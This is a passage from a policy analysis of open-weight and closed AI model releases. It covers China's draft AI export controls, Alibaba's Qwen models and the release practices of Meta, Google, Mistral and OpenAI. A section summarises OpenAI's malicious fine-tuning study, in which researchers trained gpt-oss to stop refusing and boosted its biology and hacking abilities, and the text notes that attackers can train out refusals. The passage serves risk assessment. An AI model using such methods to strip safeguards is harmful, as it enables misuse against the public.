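Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, considers this a misreading. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was about openness, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster traces the pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 measures on generative AI likewise commit the state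 to giving development and security equal emphasis.

The phrase "open source and openness" also predates today's language models. Webster found it in China's 2017 AI development plan, where it referred more generally to sharing software and technical advances. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* also says that Xi did not specifically endorse open models, and predicts that China will have both open and closed models because both serve the national interest.

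The speech does little to explain Alibaba's decisions, because Alibaba could have cited it as a reason both for publishing Qwen3.8-Max in August and for withholding Qwen4-Max in November.

### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. They issued the proposal as Announcement No. 48 and invited comments until 15 November.

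Nobody may export a technology on the catalogue's prohibited list, and exporters need a licence for anything on its restricted list, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. For all other technology, exporters only have to register the contract. The ministries want to add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list.

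The proposed export bans cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. They also cover large models trained on "core data" (China's most sensitive national data) and high-performance agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

The restricted list matters more for Max. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft list item by item, reports that a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

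- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ministries also want to restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, along with some advanced agents, chip designs and large computing clusters.

These are still proposals, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register on a government website before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must state the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected value. They have to register if they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control,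 and in any other case the ministry specifies.

Publishing weights under an open licence allows people abroad to use them, so the announcement probably covers open releases of listed models. At least one developer, the Chinese AI company MiniMax, seems to have read it this way. Token Runner reports that on 23 October MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. This took no more than a week. Registration only creates a record, so MiniMax did not have to wait for officials to approve an application.

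### How the draft treats open models

China's draft restrictions exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. News reports in October tended to emphasise that China was restricting its largest models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) named Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 as two models above 2 trillion parameters, though people could already download both. It also noted that the ministries had not named any models.

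New releases would not be exempt, but the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that companies open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences and similar measures, so in most cases they could export as soon as they filed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft.

The spokesperson also explained how the rules would apply to other ways of supplying a restricted model to foreigners:

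| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights published before the rule | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence in most cases |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
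| Installed elsewhere abroad | Licence |

The test is whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country, as weights do when someone abroad downloads them.

The draft is therefore narrower than what officials discussed in July, which was restricting foreign access in general. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests the exemption for APIs could let Alibaba and DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of technology transfers.

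Of the Chinese rules considered here, this is the first that would treat Max's weights more strictly than its API. It adds to the legal burden of publishing a large model, but a registration form and a nearly automatic licence are minor compared with the revenue at stake. This burden could decide the matter only if Alibaba was already almost undecided, or if it expected officials to be less generous than the spokesperson promised.

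### Which Qwen models would need a licence

The number of computing operations used in training is roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula leaves out the computation used to generate practice answers in later training, so the true total is somewhat higher.

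Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on about

10^26 ÷ (6 × 71 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens

Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on. If it used 36 trillion, as it did for Qwen3, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 15% of the threshold. Even with 100 trillion tokens, the total would be less than half the threshold.

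The size test gives a very different result:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 758 trillion | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 175 trillion | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 235 trillion | Yes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | About 5,600 trillion | No |

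Both Max models have more than 2 trillion parameters, regardless of how much Alibaba trained them. The tests based on parameter count and training operations give such different results because these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A dense model with 2.4 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after only about 7 trillion tokens of training.

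The ranking condition is harder to apply because it depends on which evaluations officials accept as mainstream. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth on the Artificial Analysis index in August, so it would probably have met this condition too. A small model could meet it by doing unusually well on a single evaluation, if one is enough.

None of the three conditions measures danger directly. The number of parameters is easy to check but predicts ability poorly, since Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B outscored the much larger Qwen3.7-Max within three months. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials may misjudge some models, and that an open model wrongly judged safe spreads around the world.

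The ranking test seems better suited to protecting a technological lead than to preventing misuse. A model that drops from eighth place to twelfth is as useful to an attacker as before. Its marginal risk may have fallen, but only if the models that overtook it can also be downloaded, which the test does not take into account. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan defends the catalogue as a way to protect China's economic and technological interests and to stop others from "cherry-picking" its best technology.

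Safety still seems to be one of the government's motives. The spokesperson said that AI-generated malicious code could threaten critical infrastructure and national security if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained it, and the proposed ban on exporting that technology directly addresses this danger. The draft would also put the country's most valuable models under closer supervision.

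### Does the proposal explain why Qwen4-Max is closed?

The timing suggests a possible link between the draft and Alibaba's releases. Alibaba began its preview of Qwen4-Max 26 days after the announcement and launched the model on 16 November, one day after the comment period closed. Qwen4-Max is over the size limit and closed, while Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December, is far below the limit and open. If the draft had banned open models above 2 trillion parameters, both releases would have complied.

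But the draft wasn't a ban, and under the published rules Alibaba could have registered Qwen4-Max and released it, as MiniMax was preparing to do with its own models. Any effect must therefore have come from uncertainty about the final rule or from something officials said in private.

Uncertainty about the final rule could have either delayed or hastened publication. A cautious company might wait, to avoid annoying the ministry by publishing just before the rule takes effect. But if Alibaba feared that the final rule would be stricter, it had a good reason to publish quickly, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

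A closed Qwen4-Max would not have been surprising even without the proposal. Alibaba had kept the Max model closed in four of the five generations that had one (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7), with Qwen3.8 the exception. Suppose, based on that record, that the chance of Alibaba withholding Qwen4-Max was 80% if the proposal had no influence, and 95% (an invented figure) if it did. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the proposal did or didn't have an influence should respond to a closed Qwen4-Max by raising the probability that it did from 50% to only about 54%.

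The draft also came too late to explain the earlier closed models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, has over a trillion parameters, and Alibaba kept it closed a year before anyone proposed the limit. The September 2026 update to Qwen3.8-Max also came before the draft, though after the talks. The talks could explain why Alibaba kept the update closed only if officials objected to it within three weeks of allowing the release of the original weights.

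The proposal might have influenced how Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max. Alibaba removed data on cyberattacks but kept data on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The proposal makes a similar distinction, since it would prohibit exports of malicious-code technology but only restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Alibaba had little time to retrain the model after the announcement, but it may have known earlier what was coming, because the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft.

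The similarity could easily be a coincidence, since any company worried about hacking might separate attack from defence. It is unclear whether a general model that can write malicious code would count as "malicious code generation technology". If it might, removing the attack data would be a sensible precaution for a company that wanted to keep exporting its models. But removing the data would also make Qwen4-Max easier to release openly, so it wouldn't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights.

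Alibaba's next steps could provide better evidence of whether the written rules kept it from publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max. If it was only waiting for legal certainty, it should publish them soon after the final catalogue, with automatic licences for open releases, takes effect. If it still withholds them, the rules were probably not the obstacle. The comparison would be stronger if other Chinese developers had also stopped publishing models above 2 trillion parameters after October while continuing to release smaller ones.

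### What would change Beijing's mind

The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government let their weights be published. The same reasoning applies to Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights came out five days before Webster's article. The inference is weaker if officials had not examined a model closely before its release.

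Webster thinks the government has good reasons to accept some risk. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own machines. They put pressure on American developers' high prices at a time when Washington is trying to hold China back. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can optimise their products for open models.

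Webster thinks the government is unlikely to clamp down once open models help dissidents, though observers often speculate that it will. People in China have to verify their identity to use the platforms that reach large audiences, and the state monitors those platforms closely. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights. A dissident could run an open model privately, but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and any attempt to reach the public would probably leave traces.

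Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, though this had evidently not changed the government's position by August. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found that the best Chinese models still trailed at hacking, and if officials agreed, they may have decided they could wait.

Lawfare is more confident that a clampdown is coming. It expects criminals to use very capable open models for all sorts of hacking, some of which will embarrass the Communist Party, and it argues that the party won't tolerate that political risk. Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar interviewed by Shen (2026), thinks China may conclude, as the United States has, that models like Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially openly. Webster and colleagues at Stanford had cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support for open models might not last.

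The October draft gives some support to Webster's view that hacking worries officials more than dissent does. Two of the proposed AI controls concern malicious code and software vulnerabilities, and the spokesperson cited attacks on infrastructure as a main reason for acting. But the government also promised to make open releases easy, so it had not yet decided that the risk outweighed the benefits.

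The draft would still make it easier for officials to enforce a later change of mind. Once developers need a licence to publish a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, officials could tighten control by making licences harder to get, without inventing a new system. If someone used an open Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital or power company, officials would have an obvious reason to do so. Alibaba might then keep its next Max model closed because of its capabilities, but the government would have decided what was safe to release.

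## How other developers divide open and closed models

Google, Meta and OpenAI divide their models much as Alibaba does, though Beijing's rules don't bind them. All three publish the weights of some models and keep their best for their own services. All three also appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where most of the policies set capability thresholds. The paper does not include Alibaba or the French developer Mistral. If written thresholds caused the division, companies without them should divide their models differently.

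### Google and Mistral

Google offers its main models, Gemini, only through its own services, and publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. In its 2024 report on the first Gemma models, Google argued that people could already use larger and more capable systems, so publishing Gemma would add little to the overall risk. This marginal-risk argument works only for a model that trails others, so Google couldn't have used it for a Gemini model that led the field. But Google also had a commercial reason to keep Gemini closed, since it sells access to it.

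Meta has tested models from both families on biology and chemistry. The open models' scores in this table come from Meta's description of its Muse Glimmer model, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The closed models' scores come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) |
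|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Human pathogens | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 61.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 52.0 |
| Laboratory protocols | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| Weapons-related biology | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Weapons-related chemistry | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Gemma scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on molecular biology and only about a point lower on virology, but Gemini did much better on laboratory protocols. Meta may not have used the same settings for both sets of scores. Even so, Google's open Gemma has a good part of the biological knowledge in its closed Gemini. These tests mostly measure knowledge and troubleshooting, so Gemini could still be far more useful for a long project.

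Mistral's open and closed models don't divide by capability. It published the weights of its first model in 2023, then sold the first Mistral Large only as a service in February 2024. It published the weights of Large 2 that July, under a licence that required businesses to pay. In May 2025 it kept Medium 3 closed, but in December it published the weights of Large 3, a bigger model. A fixed safety limit is unlikely to explain why Mistral released Large 3's weights but not Medium 3's.

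Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026 to challenge Chinese dominance among open-weight models. Mistral has generally presented open weights as a way for customers to control the AI they use. It is also a smaller company competing with richer ones, and based on Habibi's study, we would expect such a company to open its models more readily than one with a clear lead.

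### Meta's turn to closed models, and partly back

Meta published its Llama models for years and was the best-known American supporter of open weights until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* describes Meta as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

In August Meta partly returned to open releases. It published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it offered at the time. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot.

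Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). By then it had two newer models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), and it had launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep closed. Alibaba had done much the same with Qwen3.8-Max and its closed successors.

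Unlike Alibaba, Meta gave a reason. According to Kitson, Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology because of security and performance. It isn't clear what Wang meant by "performance", and "security" could refer to misuse by attackers or theft by competitors. Meta published no performance data on Muse Wonder, so it's hard to judge whether the model has abilities the company would consider too dangerous to release.

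Meta's leaders also make a safety argument for openness. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. Kitson points out a tension between Meta's own conduct and Zuckerberg's suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

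Meta's published tests make the release of Muse Spark Open harder to understand. In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for hacking. It then lowered the risk to "moderate or lower" with several layers of protection. Some of these depended on monitoring users, for example by studying their activity over long periods, which Meta can't do when people run a model on their own machines.

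Three months later, Meta published the weights of what was presumably the next version. Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. But attackers can train out the extra refusals, so they can't fully replace the monitoring. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical forum post about an earlier version of Meta's policy, interpreted the policy as mostly meaning that Meta wouldn't release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. If that interpretation still applied, Meta must have thought that this model fell below the limit even without the monitoring, or that the limit had changed.

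The limit could have moved because of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. Kimi K3 was already available to download, and it scored within about six points of Muse Spark 1.1 on every test in the table. Meta had made this argument openly for Muse Glimmer in August, saying the model was weaker than larger open-weight models and so unlikely to enable new threats. Meta tested Glimmer's chemical and biological abilities, but only inferred that its hacking risk was low, because it was generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0.

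European law probably doesn't explain the October release. Kitson links it to an exemption in the EU's AI Act that spares open-source models some documentation. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would pass that threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training, roughly what Alibaba used for the much smaller Qwen3. Even below the threshold, the commercial limits in Meta's licence may disqualify the model.

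### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, the company's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

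The work had four parts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its general abilities survived.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, plant errors in laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string.
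4. They compared the results with o3, with open models and, for biology, with human experts. The open models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the researchers used o3 as a baseline.

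The training made a substantial difference in biology. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for the public scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In OpenAI's biology tests, it was one point ahead of o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and behind on everything else. In four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

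The training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3 throughout. In simulated networks, which require chaining many steps together, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every attempt without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an attacker on a live network would risk discovery. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early.

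OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release decision as two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it that far. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

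### Weak points in OpenAI's tests

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, though other researchers had got better results by splitting the work among several copies. They also didn't try restoring the material on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

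Another limitation is that the researchers gave gpt-oss malicious training but tested the other open models without it. DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3 might also have improved with such training, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss may have been smaller than the results suggest. On one test of practical laboratory problems, though, gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models even before the malicious training.

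The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. If o3 was closer to the High threshold than the company believed, so was the modified gpt-oss, which matched it in the SecureBio tests. SecureBio and METR gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI set the threshold, trained the model and interpreted the results.

The study's findings can also go out of date, because attackers will be able to use better tools and training methods on gpt-oss than OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues accept the "boiling frog" objection to marginal risk and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

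In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its gpt-oss models that classifies content according to a written policy. It doesn't seem to have released the weights of a much stronger general model since. A year later, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which it would be unlikely to do if OpenAI had released a better one.

### Four points of comparison

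| | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in advance | Yes | Yes | None published |
| Test of a modified model | Yes, trained for biology and hacking | Not mentioned in the announcement | None published |
| Published result on dangerous abilities | Detailed paper and model card | Model card, with a full report promised | None, only general and programming scores |
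| Decision rule | Two questions and an internal review | Two named posts, and a required risk level | None published |

Meta's decision rule is more definite than OpenAI's. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate a model before safeguards, and one of them then decides whether to approve it, ask for more tests or require more protection. Meta also promises to update its risk report when it opens a closed model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their study was only one part of a broader decision, so a reader can't tell exactly which result would have stopped the release.

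Meta's rule may also have changed between July and October. It rated Muse Spark 1.1 under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework but Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The change may be only in name, but a threshold is useful to outsiders only if they can tell whether it has changed.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights. Meta could be just as strict if it counted only the safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released, but it would have to show which safeguards it counted.

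Critics can dispute OpenAI's training data or the standard it used, but Alibaba has published no similar tests for them to examine, even if it ran some privately.

### Why a written threshold doesn't settle the motive

OpenAI's treatment of o3 shows that a company with a threshold can still withhold a model for other reasons. OpenAI rated o3 below its High threshold in both biology and hacking but never published the weights. It did publish gpt-oss, which it could train to do about as well as o3 in the SecureBio tests. OpenAI might have worried that malicious training would raise o3 to High, but a simpler explanation is that it was selling access to the model.

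OpenAI now has a much stronger safety reason to keep its best models closed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI had already kept its best models closed for years before any of them reached that level.

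Alibaba could be in the same position. It might have kept Max closed at first to earn money from it, then come to believe that Qwen4-Max was also too dangerous to publish. Max would have stayed closed throughout, so Alibaba's release decisions would not show that its reasons had changed.

Safety policies also don't reliably predict which companies publish their best models. Mistral published its largest model, and Moonshot published its largest, Kimi K3. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3, citing safety, and then published it. Google, Meta and OpenAI have written safety thresholds and keep their best models closed, but they are also much larger businesses with popular products. Alibaba has a similar business but not a similar safety policy, and it divides its models the same way. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the division comes more from shared commercial incentives than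 from a shared view of what is dangerous.

Alibaba publishes no results on biological risks, and cost is unlikely to be the reason. Malicious fine-tuning is expensive, but the tests in Meta's comparison need only a finished model and a set of questions. Meta published results from those tests for Qwen3.6-27B, and OpenAI published biology results for Qwen3 Thinking, because each wanted to show that its own release would add little to what people could already download.
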